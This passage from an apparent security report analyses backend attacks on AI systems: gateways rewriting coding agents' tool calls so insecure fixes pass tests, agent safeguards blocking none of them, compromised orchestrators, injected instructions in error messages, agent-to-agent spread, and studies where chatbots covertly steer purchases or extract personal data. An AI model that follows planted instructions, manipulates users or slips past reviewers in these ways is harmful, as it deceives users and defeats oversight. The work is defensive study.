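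In the other experiment, the team set up relays with weak passwords or known flaws on 20 domains and 20 IP addresses. The relays received more than 40,000 unauthorized access attempts from 147 addresses, according to Help Net Security. Some of these were probably automated scans, but other people's routers then began sending real traffic through the relays. This traffic totaled about 2 billion tokens, included 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or computers, and exposed 99 credentials.

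Those developers had probably never heard of the relays, because each had configured a single router and someone further along the chain had added the rest. A company that uses an outside gateway therefore needs to know which services it forwards requests to, as well as how well the gateway is run.

An attacker could have changed the commands in any of the 440 sessions. In 401 of them (91%), the agent ran tool calls without asking for approval, so an altered command would have run immediately. People who buy resold access may be less cautious than a company's developers, so the share is probably lower in a typical workplace.

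### Altered fixes that pass the tests

Luo and colleagues measured how a gateway can affect a coding agent's work. They installed new-api, a popular open-source gateway, on their own machines and had it alter the edits proposed by three proprietary models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two open-weight ones (MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.1).

The most realistic test used bugs in Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, taken from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs. Each bug came with public tests that a developer would run. The researchers added a hidden check for a security flaw, such as one that lets outsiders skip the login or run code in a visitor's browser. The gateway changed part of the fix to introduce the flaw. Twelve of the 18 bugs were suitable, which gave about 60 runs across the five models.

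The altered code failed the hidden security check in 69.0% of runs, compared with 10.5% when nobody interfered. It passed the public tests in 51.7% of runs, compared with roughly 60% without the attack. The paper's introduction overstates the result by describing the security check as defeated in 69.0% of cases "with public tests still passing", since only 51.7% of runs passed those tests. The two percentages show only that between 21% and 52% of the fixes were both insecure and apparently working, which would be serious even at the low end.

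The team then gave each model 100 programming exercises from the APPS collection. The weakened behavior appeared in 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests, and in 72.6% of all exercises, including those the models failed. The first figure is so high because the gateway altered nearly every solution and the tests weren't designed to detect the change. It is strong evidence that these tests don't catch this kind of change, but it doesn't show how often attackers succeed in practice.

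#### Why the passing tests misled developers

Public tests usually check that software does what users want. A test that a web page displays comments correctly can pass whether or not the code first disables any malicious script in them. The agent checks its work by running the same tests, then reports that it has verified the fix.

Developers have other evidence, but all of it is produced after the response passes through the gateway. The *diff*, a list of the lines that changed, shows the altered code but not the model's original. The transcript records the altered response as the model's. If the tests, the agent's report, the diff and the transcript agree, a developer may count them as four independent confirmations, although all four depend on the same altered response.

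Luo and colleagues demonstrated this on Claude Code with a real Django bug. The model repaired the bug and left a nearby safety feature alone. The gateway then changed one line so that the site would display untrusted text without disabling scripts in it. All the unit tests passed, and the agent reported a verified fix. This happened with all five models.

They say that no signal a developer routinely inspects would have revealed the change. This seems a little too strong for the diff, since someone who knew Django's security functions and read the changed line carefully could have recognized the problem. The claim is more convincing for a busy reviewer who sees a small edit and passing checks.

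Automated checks of the code's content also did poorly. The team set a perplexity filter, which looks for unnatural text, to flag about 5% of normal code. It caught 30% of the altered APPS solutions and 9% of the altered Django fixes. The filter missed most of the altered code because that code was valid and plausible.

#### Beyond coding

The team also tested agents that do other work, using the Agent Security Bench (ASB), a set of simulated jobs with malicious goals attached. Altering the response at the gateway redirected the agent in 89.1% of tasks. Prompt injection did so in 42.6% of tasks when the attacker typed the instruction as the user, and in 28.1% when the instruction was in content the agent read.

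Luo and colleagues warn that this comparison is "not like-for-like". Prompt injection has to persuade a model trained to resist it, while the gateway changes the answer after the model has finished. The gap between the figures therefore shows only that defenses inside the model don't protect against changes made outside it, not that one technique is cleverer than the other.

Results varied by model here too, which is surprising if the model can't affect whether the attack succeeds. The gateway attack succeeded on 94–99% of tasks with four of the models but on 61.9% with Claude Opus 4.6. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps, because these tasks take several steps, a cautious model may flag the result of an earlier, altered step. If so, a cautious model can limit some of the damage afterward but can't stop the altered action from running.

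On AgentDojo, a benchmark covering banking, travel and office tasks, the gateway attack succeeded 72.5% of the time, and the agent still completed the user's own task about half the time. Users are less likely to suspect a problem when they get what they asked for. The main figures all come from single runs, and the Django result is the least precise, with an error range of about 58% to 77%.

### Coding agents and their safeguards

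Coding agents usually have their own safeguards, such as permission settings and automatic review. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, tested whether the safeguards in Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode would stop a hostile router. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, 100 each for running harmful code, writing bugs into programs, stealing private data and installing compromised software.

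The team first recorded each agent's normal work on three real software tasks, then replayed the recordings with one malicious call inserted at a random point. This kept the model's behavior constant, so any difference came from the insertion. With 400 calls and three tasks, each combination of agent and settings had 1,200 runs. The router altered responses at four levels of subtlety, from replacing the whole response to making changes much harder to notice.

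The *defense success rate* is the share of malicious calls that a safeguard blocked before they ran. It was 0% for all four agents at all four levels. Settings that sound more restrictive also scored 0%, for two reasons:

- **Some restrictions exist only in the prompt.** Claude Code's plan mode is supposed to let the agent read files and propose changes without making any. In the tests, an instruction to the model was all that enforced this rule, so it had no effect on a call that the router had written.
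- **The reviewer used the same router.** Some agents ask a model to check risky actions before running them. That request passed through the hostile router too, so the router could tamper with the review.

The tests excluded Claude Code's default mode, which repeatedly asks a person to approve actions, because the team was studying automated behavior. The 0% therefore doesn't show that human approval is useless. A person who approves the call just before it runs sees the altered version and can reject it if they know what it should contain. At the invented firm, a confirmation window showing the new address for Harlow would help a buyer who knows Dana Reyes's address, but not one who relies on the assistant to look it up.

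Switching models didn't change the defense success rate either, which was 0% with all four models the team ran behind Claude Code. The completion rate for the ordinary coding task fell by less than one percentage point with two DeepSeek models and by about seven points with Kimi-2.7 Code and Qwen3.6-Plus, so someone judging by finished work might not notice a problem with any of them.

#### Added defenses

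Fu and colleagues then added two defenses to Claude Code. One was an *allowlist*, which blocks any command that contacts a website or installs a package not on an approved list. The other was a separate LLM that reviewed each call and connected to its provider without going through the router.

| Defense | Malicious calls blocked | Harmless calls as a share of everything blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' own settings | 0% | Not reported |
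| Allowlist | 31–44% | 30–44% |
| Separate LLM reviewer | 39–64% | 9–53% |

The ranges for the reviewer cover four models and all four levels of alteration. In most combinations of model and level, the reviewer let through about half of the malicious calls or more. The separate connection helped because the reviewer received its own instructions unchanged, but the reviewer still had to judge whether a plausible command was harmful without knowing what the original model had written.

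The review process also never examined calls that edited an existing file, although 49 of the 400 malicious calls did this. The one-line change in the Claude Code demonstration by Luo and colleagues was a file edit, so the process would probably not have examined it.

Liu, Shou and colleagues got a much better result from an allowlist. According to Crosley, it blocked all 1,000 malicious calls in a test and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless ones. The malicious calls either downloaded something from an attacker's website or installed an attacker's package, both of which an allowlist is designed to catch. The July study also included calls that wrote bugs into local files, which involve no website or package. When they tested an attacker who knew about the allowlist, the allowlist failed every time. An allowlist is useful against careless attackers, but the 100% figure is a poor guide to how well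 it works against a capable intruder.

These results come from three tasks and a hand-made set of attacks, and the team ran each pairing once. Other environments would give different percentages for the added defenses. The 0% is less likely to depend on the tasks, because its cause is that none of the agents could check whether a tool call came from the model. (The section on containment covers two proposed remedies: Luo and colleagues suggest that providers sign tool calls, and Xie and colleagues propose routers sealed against their own operators.)

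### What a compromised orchestrator can override

An orchestrator makes decisions, unlike a gateway, which carries messages that other components have written. In a system with several agents, the orchestrator also combines their results, so an intruder there can control the outcome without compromising any agent.

*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with *multi-agent debate*, in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. An orchestrator then reads the final answers and decides. In the tests, five agents debated for one round. They could read files and recommend actions, but only the orchestrator could change anything, for example by saving a file or sending a payment. The agents and orchestrator ran on GPT-4o by default.

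To simulate a compromised orchestrator, the team added malicious instructions to its system prompt. They wrote a different version for each goal:

- To produce a wrong answer, the orchestrator ignored the agents and returned an answer that the attacker had chosen.
- To cause an unauthorized action, it told agents to open a file outside the task or called a forbidden tool itself.
- To waste money, it gave the agents irrelevant calculations.

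On 100 question-answering tasks, the attack turned every answer that would have been right into a wrong one, and it caused an unauthorized read or write every time. The typical run also used about 1.8 times as many tokens as normal. Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe the test as a "direct-control baseline". Its design almost guarantees a high success rate, because an attacker who writes the final answer doesn't need to win the debate. The test is mainly useful as a comparison for attacks in which the orchestrator hasn't been compromised.

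#### When only a worker is hostile

The same team replaced the instructions of one, two or three of the five debating agents. With one hostile agent, 8–15% of the previously correct answers became wrong, depending on the agent's instructions. With three hostile agents pushing the same wrong answer, 28% did. Without an attack, GPT-4o answered only about 53 of the 100 questions correctly, so 8% is four questions.

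At most 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one. The wrong results came mostly from the orchestrator, which sometimes accepted the majority's answer. On a question about the highest-grossing film, three hostile agents kept answering *Avengers: Endgame*. The two honest agents had correctly named *Avatar* but became unsure, and the orchestrator chose *Endgame*. In another version of the test, three hostile agents all ended up naming *Titanic*, but the orchestrator chose *Avatar* because the evidence for it was better.

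An uncompromised orchestrator is therefore a defense against hostile workers, and a better model makes that defense stronger. When the team used GPT-5 for every role, three cooperating hostile agents changed 6.9% of the correct answers, and with GPT-6 Astra they changed 3.3%. A better model gives no similar protection if an intruder controls the orchestrator's code, because the code can discard the model's output.

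The group was much worse at resisting unauthorized actions than wrong answers. When three hostile agents asked for a forbidden file, an unauthorized read followed in every run. When they asked for a forbidden change, an unauthorized read or write followed in 96% of runs. Some of that 96% may be harmless, because the orchestrator sometimes saved its own notes to a file, which the benchmark counts as unauthorized.

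In a banking example, the user asked the system only to update an address. A planted instruction led the agents to open an old bill, which contained a request for payment. Two of the five agents recommended paying it. After the agents debated, all five did, and the orchestrator, which had not been compromised, sent 98.70 from the user's account. A single agent that read the same two files updated the address and stopped. Having agents check one another can spread a mistaken action as well as correct it.

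#### Other tests of hostile workers

Results for a single hostile worker vary widely, partly because researchers define success differently. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested teams of four specialized agents under Magentic-One, an orchestrator design from the AutoGen software kit. One agent that deliberately gave wrong or disruptive output succeeded in 20–60% of cases, depending on the model. Agents that had to cooperate on a malicious task succeeded in 2–12%, partly because an attack could fail if only one of them did its part. The models dated from GPT-4 to Qwen3, so the results are a poor guide to current ones. Kavathekar and colleagues also warn that an orchestrator introduces "a single point of failure", but they did not test a compromised one.

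Newer models can still be bad at deciding which agent should do a job. *The Show-Up Attack* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested a supervising agent with nine workers that had separate duties, such as messages, payments and web searches. A hostile worker tried to persuade the supervisor to involve it in tasks outside its duties. The tests covered 188 tasks and six recent models. The attack succeeded up to 93% of the time with GPT-5.6 Sol as the supervisor, but only about 30% of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so stronger models are not always more resistant. Sometimes the hostile worker entirely took over assigning tasks, which is part of the orchestrator's job, without any access to the orchestrator's code.

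*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) describes a similar route in a system of six agents. Attacks that began with one agent and spread through the coordination between agents succeeded 28% of the time. They also did the most damage per successful attack, because one agent's failure caused the whole system to fail.

| Who is hostile | Test | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
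| Orchestrator | MADBench, GPT-4o | A right answer becomes wrong | 100% |
| One of five agents | MADBench, GPT-4o | A right answer becomes wrong | 8–15% |
| Three of five agents, cooperating | MADBench, GPT-4o | A right answer becomes wrong | 28% |
| Three of five agents, cooperating | MADBench, GPT-6 Astra | A right answer becomes wrong | 3% |
| One of four agents | TAMAS, older models | The agent disrupts or corrupts the task | 20–60% |
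| One or more of nine workers | Show-up attack, recent models | The worker joins a task outside its duties | Up to 93% |

Only the four MADBench rows are comparable with one another. In every other row, as in MADBench's tests of hostile agents, the attacker has to influence a benign orchestrator. A backend attacker who has taken over the orchestrator bypasses that step, just as an intruder at the gateway bypasses the model.

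Many orchestrators, such as Kestra, are ordinary programs rather than models following a prompt, so an attacker who controls one does not have to get past a model that might refuse.

Suppose the invented firm divides its purchasing work among three agents. One drafts the email, one compares the supplier's address with the signed contract, and one checks for confidential files. If the drafting agent is hostile, the address check can still catch a false recipient. If the orchestrator is hostile, it can skip the check or send the email after the checking agent has objected. The firm would be better protected if the email tool itself compared the address with the contract and refused to send on a mismatch, because the orchestrator couldn't bypass that check. This works only if the intruder can't also change the tool or the contract records.

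## Estimating how many people a breach reaches and how much it changes

An intruder in the orchestrator could affect every task the invented firm's assistant performs, while a forged document might affect only a few dozen people. To decide which weakness to fix first, the firm needs a rough estimate of the harm from each. One way to get it is to multiply four quantities:

expected harm = *U* × *p* × *e* × *s*

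| Quantity | Meaning | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| *U*, exposed users | People whose requests meet the tampering at least once during the *dwell time*, the time between the first tampering and its removal | Usage logs give the number of users per day; the dwell time is a guess until someone finds the breach |
| *p*, compliance | Chance that the model follows the planted text once it is in the context | Attack tests, usually on another model and another wording |
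| *e*, effect | Chance that an altered answer changes what a person believes or does, or that an altered action goes through | Experiments on people for a few topics; a guess for the rest |
| *s*, severity | Average cost of one such case | The firm's own records at best |

### Exposed users

Suppose a breach at the firm lasts 14 days. A quarter of the users open the assistant on any given day, so each user has a 0.75 chance of staying away. If days are independent, the chance of staying away for all 14 is 0.75^14, or about 0.018. Everyone else meets a changed system prompt:

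40,000 × (1 − 0.75^14) ≈ 39,300 users

If the application loads a memory into every request from one team of 200, the same rule gives 200 × (1 − 0.75^14), or about 196 users.

A forged document takes two more steps, because it reaches only the requests that retrieve it. Suppose 1% of requests do.

1. Someone who sends five requests in a day has a 1 − 0.99^5 = 4.9% chance of retrieving the document at least once.
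2. Only a quarter of users are active on a given day, so the daily chance for any one user is 0.25 × 4.9%, or 1.23%.
3. Over 14 days, 40,000 × (1 − 0.9877^14) ≈ 6,300 users.

The next table repeats the calculation for other dwell times.

| Dwell time | Changed system prompt | Document retrieved by 1% of requests | Always-loaded memory for one team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10,000 | 490 | 50 |
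| 7 days | 34,700 | 3,300 | 173 |
| 14 days | 39,300 | 6,300 | 196 |
| 30 days | 40,000 | 12,400 | 200 |

Finding the breach after 7 days instead of 14 nearly halves the number of people the document reaches, but cuts the number the changed system prompt reaches by only 12%. The changed prompt reaches most users within a week, so the firm would have to catch it in the first day or two to protect many of them. Fixing it quickly still helps users it has already reached, because each further day adds 50,000 requests, each of which could cause harm.

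The number of users the document reaches depends heavily on how often the application retrieves it. If the application retrieves it for 0.1% of requests, it reaches about 690 users in 14 days. At 10%, it reaches about 31,200.

Treating each day's users as independent probably makes the totals too high, because people tend to use the assistant habitually. If the same 10,000 people used it every day, a changed prompt would reach only those 10,000. If 8,000 people used it every day and another 2,000 were drawn at random each day from the remaining 32,000, it would reach about 27,000. Excluding weekends has a smaller effect, since the original formula still gives about 37,700 for the ten working days in the fortnight.

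Habits matter even more for documents. Over 14 days, the document that 1% of requests retrieve appears in 7,000 requests. Those requests come from about 6,300 people if every user is equally likely to ask about its subject, but from fewer than 400 if they all come from the same 1% of staff. The firm can use its logs to count how many different people opened the assistant or retrieved a given document in any past fortnight.

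### Whether the model follows the planted text

Success rates in the attack tests on memory stores and agents ranged from a few percent to nearly 100%, so *p* is much less certain than *U*. The estimate also depends on whether a rate applies to each request or each user.

Suppose the model follows a malicious line in the system prompt 10% of the time (*p* = 10%). If the outcome depends on something fixed for each user, such as the kind of work they do, the line affects 10% of the 39,300 exposed users, or about 3,900. If the outcome is independent for each request, regular users will eventually get an altered answer, and the total is about 31,200. The difference is small for the forged document, because most people retrieve it only once. With *p* at 50%, the two assumptions give about 3,200 and 3,300 users.

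Compliance also depends on where the text appears. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, tested coding agents that had to repair software connected to a third-party backend service. They put the same malicious instruction in a help document, a log file, and the error message that the service returned when the agent called it. GPT-5.4-mini carried out the instruction 9% of the time from the document, 36% from the log and 93% from the error message. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 2%, 58% and 98%. The agent had just caused the error and needed to fix it, which probably made the instruction look like part of the job. A firm that measured *p* with planted documents would badly underestimate the risk from a compromised service that the agent calls.

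#### Why compliance drops out at the gateway

An intruder at the gateway can rewrite a tool call after the model has produced it. This attack doesn't depend on the model following planted text, so the estimate becomes *U* × *e* × *s*. Here *e* is mainly the chance that the software runs the altered call, which was close to 100% for the coding agents tested earlier with their own safeguards.

The firm's staff send Harlow Supplies 20 emails a day, or 280 over 14 days. If a forged page with a false address is retrieved every time and the model uses that address half the time, 140 emails go to the wrong place. An intruder at the gateway can redirect all 280, whichever model the firm uses.

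For a gateway, *U* is better read as an upper limit. The intruder could reach 39,300 people in two weeks but may alter only a few valuable calls to stay hidden.

### The blast radius in CARI

Fu, Wu and colleagues are among the few researchers to measure a blast radius directly. In their test, one malicious developer controlled a backend service used by ten coding agents, each owned by a different developer. The service had ten endpoints, each with its own attack, and each agent called one of them while doing ordinary work. The attacks included collecting network details, stealing keys, installing an unapproved package and trapping the agent in a loop of pointless retries. They defined the blast radius as the share of the ten agents that carried out the attack, and repeated the test 15 times for each model.

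| Model | Average share of agents compromised |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% |
| Codestral-2508 | 98.7% |

Every agent in this design reaches a malicious endpoint, so the test measures only compliance. The figures of 84.7% and 98.0% are also the average success rates that the CARI team found when it attacked single agents in the Python version of its project. The experiment confirms that one service can compromise many developers' agents, but it can't be used to estimate how many of a firm's agents would call that service in a given week.

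Each figure also combines results from ten different attacks. In the single-agent tests on the Python project, GPT-5.4-mini installed the unapproved package every time but added the attacker's login key only 40% of the time. An attacker who sent the same attack to ten agents could therefore compromise all of them or about four, depending on the attack.

The result also depends on the agent software. The blast-radius test used a simple research agent. In OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4-mini, the ten attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time on average, and in Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 they succeeded 58.7% of the time. Both products completely resisted two of the attacks until the researchers replaced explicit commands with vaguer diagnostic language, which raised those attacks' success rates to between 33% and 47%. All of these models are older or smaller than the best ones available in late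 2026, so the percentages may be too high for a firm that uses a leading model.

Instructions to the agent can lower *p*, but the agent may then complete fewer legitimate requests. With only a general warning that error messages might be unsafe, GPT-5.4-mini still carried out 66.0% of the attacks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 94.7%. A detailed list of forbidden actions cut these rates to 11.3% and 6.0%, but the agents then completed only 20.7% and 60.7% of comparable legitimate requests.

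Counting compromised agents can also miss how much each one costs. In the retry attack, the service sent the agent instructions to keep trying until the hundredth attempt. The average successful attack used 12 million tokens, compared with about 6,000 for the same task without the attack, so one compromised agent could cost as much to run as 2,000 ordinary ones.

### Spread from agent to agent

A planted instruction can tell an agent to copy it into something that other agents will read. Epidemiologists have a rule for whether an infection like this grows, and it carries over to agents:

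*R* = *k* × *p*

*k* is the number of other agents that read what a compromised agent writes, and *p* is the chance that each of them obeys the instruction and passes it on. *R* is the average number of new agents that each compromised agent compromises. The spread dies out if *R* is below 1 and can grow if *R* is above 1.

With three readers and a 20% chance, *R* is 0.6, and an outbreak reaches an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 agents, including the first. With ten readers and the same chance, *R* is 2, and the expected total after five rounds is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 agents. The difference comes entirely from the number of readers, because the model is equally resistant in both cases.

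Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, concluded from published injection rates that if ten agents read a channel, one compromised agent can start an outbreak even when all of them use the leading model that best resisted planted instructions in one benchmark. Ten readers are enough under the formula whenever *p* is above 10%.

The CARI team also showed that an instruction can pass along a chain of agents. The first agent collected its machine's network address and wrote a new test file containing the instruction, the next agent ran that file, and so on. With each of three models, the instruction survived all five handovers. But each agent had only one successor, so *R* could not be more than 1. Five successes in a row would happen one time in twenty even if the true chance per handover were only 55%. The team presents the result as a demonstration, not an estimate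 of *p*.

The outbreak rule has several limits:

- **It describes an average.** With ten readers and a 20% chance, about one outbreak in six dies out by luck even though *R* is 2.
- **It ignores repeat readers.** In a firm with 200 agents, growth has to slow after a few rounds because many of the readers are already compromised.
- **It assumes that agents succeed or fail independently.** Ten copies of one model reading the same text are likely to react alike. A 20% chance might then mean that one wording in five compromises everybody and the other four compromise nobody.
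- **It treats *p* as constant.** Agents may reword the instruction as they copy it, which could weaken it, and different agents hold different permissions.
- **It gives no speed.** Ten agents that read a channel once a week spread an instruction much more slowly than ten that read it every minute.

In a backend breach, the intruder usually doesn't need an outbreak, because a changed prompt or shared document reaches all its readers directly. The rule is more useful for judging whether false content will keep spreading after the repair. In the earlier example, deleting a forged page left 50 users with a false address in their own memories. Nobody else's assistant reads those memories, so *k* is 0 and the address can't spread. If a team of 200 shared one memory store, each false entry would have up to 199 other readers, and a chance of just over 0.5% of spreading through each reader would be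 enough to keep it going.

### Effects on people's opinions

When the assistant only gives advice, the harm depends on whether the person acts on it. The experiment closest to a covert prompt edit is by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. In the first group, the chatbot covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third did the same, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

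The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, equivalent to 21 points.

If an intruder at the invented firm had the assistant argue the same way, with the full eight-week effect, about 390 of the 39,300 exposed users would change their answer. Two weeks would probably change fewer. The firm should not multiply by *p* again, because the 1-point effect already allows for conversations in which the topic never came up or the chatbot argued badly.

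An intruder could order the assistant to argue openly, but Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot can't force anyone into such a conversation. Users would also complain on the first day if a work assistant started campaigning.

When people are willing to talk with it, AI can be very persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and championship debaters in 18,978 conversations. AI was more persuasive, even when the experts chose their topics, prepared in advance and stood to win £1,000. Its advantage seems to come from producing more information faster, since coached experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. In the last experiment, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations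 to Save the Children.

Not every conversation about money changes what people do, however. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed it first with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody, and neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers. One likely reason the result differs from Hackenburg and colleagues' is that their AI was trying to raise money, while this one was an adviser.

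In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) puts AI's lead over the experts in the Hackenburg study at about 5 points, but finds no evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments. That absence is weak evidence, since successful covert persuasion would be hard to detect, but it is consistent with the small effect that Velez and colleagues measured under realistic conditions.

If a breach changes people's opinions, the change may last after the breach ends. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a persuasive conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. Restoring the original prompt prevents new harm but doesn't return everyone to their earlier opinion.

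### Purchases and personal data

Covert steering has a much larger effect on shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers to choose an e-book to keep. They secretly picked a fifth of the catalog as "sponsored", so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

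The last column below shows how well participants spotted the promotion, measured as the share of the products they named as promoted that really were. Participants who noticed nothing scored zero.

| How the shop promoted the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page lists them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot lists them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
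| Chatbot has instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot has instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last row best matches a careful intruder. Concealment cut the chatbot's sales of sponsored books by a third, but it still sold far more of them than the search page, and few people noticed. All five models followed the instructions, with no significant differences between them, so a firm could not have protected its staff by choosing a different one.

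Warnings helped little. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was too small to rule out chance. When Salvi and colleagues told participants afterward which books the shop had promoted, the share who kept their book instead of taking $1 fell by only about 5 points, from roughly a third. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* describes an experiment in which 2,500 people wrote about social issues with a biased AI assistant. Their views moved toward the assistant's, and warnings before or after made no difference. A firm that tells its staff about a breach should ask them to review specific decisions, because general advice to be careful may not undo much.

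In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of manipulative advice on 233 people. For each made-up situation, participants rated one good option and three harmful ones, then talked to an assistant. In financial situations, about 61% of those whose assistant had a hidden aim moved toward a harmful option. For a neutral assistant, the paper gives 28% in one place and 36% in another. In emotional situations, such as handling a conflict, the figures were 42% with a hidden aim and 13% with a neutral assistant. Giving the assistant a list of psychological tactics had almost no further effect, so an intruder would need little skill beyond writing down the goal.

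Intruders can also use an assistant to get personal information from its users. For *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues changed the system prompts of three open-weight models and assigned 502 people to the resulting chatbots. More than 90% of the people who talked to a malicious version gave away personal information, compared with 24% who did so on an optional form. The models had refused a direct request to collect such data, but complied once the prompt gave them a role such as investigator or detective.

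A chatbot that asked bluntly collected the most information, but people trusted it less and gave false answers more often. A chatbot that offered sympathy and shared stories collected less, but still far more than an ordinary chatbot, and people trusted it as much as the ordinary one. The models are old, and most of the information was not very sensitive, such as age, hobbies and country. Employees might tell a familiar work assistant more than these participants told a stranger's chatbot, or less if they think their employer reads the logs.

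### Why political results may not carry over to money and health

The gap between 1 point for covert political argument and 18 for covert book promotion is large, even allowing for different methods, and has several plausible explanations.

People usually have an opinion about an economic policy before they open a chatbot, and that opinion may be tied to their party or friends. Someone who asks which fund has lower fees, or whether two medicines are safe together, is asking because they don't know, so the chatbot has less of an existing opinion to argue against.

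Exposure also differs. In the political experiment, the chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, whereas a person with a medical question raises the subject and is ready to act on the answer.

A false dose or account number also does its harm the first time someone uses it, whereas changing an election means shifting many people's views and keeping them shifted until they vote.

The best direct comparison is *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants either discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, or read one-sided information cards. They could then back their choice with part of a small bonus.

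Gemini had its strongest effects in finance, where it changed people's stated choices and made them more willing to stake their bonus. In policy it changed beliefs and made people more willing to sign a petition. It had little effect in health, and none on spending there. According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending*, the researchers think Gemini's safeguards on health topics may have made its answers cautious and repetitive.

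The study therefore supports treating finance, but not health, as more exposed than politics. The health result may reflect one model's safeguards more than patients' susceptibility. It also concerned invented supplements with mild side effects, whereas a false dose stated as fact involves no visible persuasion. Results differed between countries in every area, mostly between India and the other two.

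When Akbulut and colleagues told Gemini to use tactics such as fear or guilt, 30.3% of its messages in the policy conversations contained them. When they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive, 8.8% did, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how far they moved people on policy. A filter that looks for manipulative language could therefore miss the second version.

None of these experiments put large sums or real treatments at stake, since doing so would be unethical. People may be more careful with their savings than with a $1 bonus, or may check with a bank or doctor. The figures are a reason to take the risk of covert financial advice seriously, but they don't measure *e* for a mortgage or a prescription.

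### Severity

Severity can outweigh all the other factors. The next table applies the method to three 14-day breaches at the invented firm. If one exposed user in 20 asks the assistant to recommend a product, and the covert-promotion result holds (an increase of 18.3 percentage points over the search page), the first breach leads to 39,300 × 5% × 18.3%, or about 360 extra purchases. For the third, suppose one of the firm's tools pays supplier invoices. All the costs are guesses.

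| Breach | Cases | Assumed cost per case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed prompt promotes the attacker's products | 360 | $30 | $10,800 |
| Forged page sends half the Harlow emails astray | 140 | $50 | $7,000 |
| Gateway intruder changes the account number on one payment | 1 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

The breach that touches one transaction costs the most, so ranking services by users reached would put them in the wrong order. But if *p*, *e* and *s* could each be three times too high or too low, a total could be off by a factor of 27. The payment is only 20 to 30 times larger than the other two totals, so in the worst case this ranking could also be wrong. A firm would learn more by checking the largest payment its tools can make than by refining its estimate of the number of users.

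An agent's permissions, such as that limit on payments, are the best guide to the highest possible severity. Shi and colleagues point out that an agent keeps all its permissions after false information corrupts its view of the world. They propose dividing the system's current trust in the agent by how destructive the requested action could be. The system would run the action if the ratio is high, ask a person if it is middling, and block the action if it is low.

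The formula also assumes that each case causes harm separately, which is wrong when many agents act on the same thing at once. Wang and Saxena simulated a stock market in which AI agents responded to a fake headline. With 200 agents that followed one DeepSeek model's decisions, the market crashed in 93% of runs when the headline reached all of them and in none when it reached half. With 400 agents, it crashed in every run in both cases. When the agents traded on separate schedules instead of a shared one, 400 agents caused a crash in 13% of runs and 600 in 97%. Near such a threshold, a small increase in the number of exposed agents can turn a harmless breach into a very damaging one.

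## Comparing a backend breach with an attack on the model alone

An attacker who can't get into any of the invented firm's services can still attack the model through prompt injection, covered earlier, or by jailbreaking it, poisoning its training data or altering its weights. A jailbreak usually affects a single conversation, while a poisoned model can misbehave in every product built on it, including products with well-protected backends.

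### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a message worded to get around the model's safety training, and sending one requires only a user account. Its effect stays inside the attacker's session and ends with it, because the model's weights don't change and other users' contexts are separate. The firm has no records to restore afterward, but it can add a filter for that jailbreak, and the model's developer can train the next version to resist it.

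Suppose an employee persuades the firm's assistant to draft a fake invoice, which it would normally refuse. About 10,000 people use the assistant that day, and the others get their usual answers. If the employee shares the wording, colleagues can repeat the trick, but only on purpose. A changed system prompt would reach about 39,300 people in two weeks without any of them doing anything unusual.

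The damage can spread further if the session has powerful tools. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, built agents on 18 models, gave them command-line access, and sent them encoded malware with instructions to run it. Seventeen did. If an agent like this works on a server that other users share, a jailbreak can become a backend breach. The models date from July 2025, but attackers used a similar method on Wiz's decoys in 2026.

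### Poisoned training data

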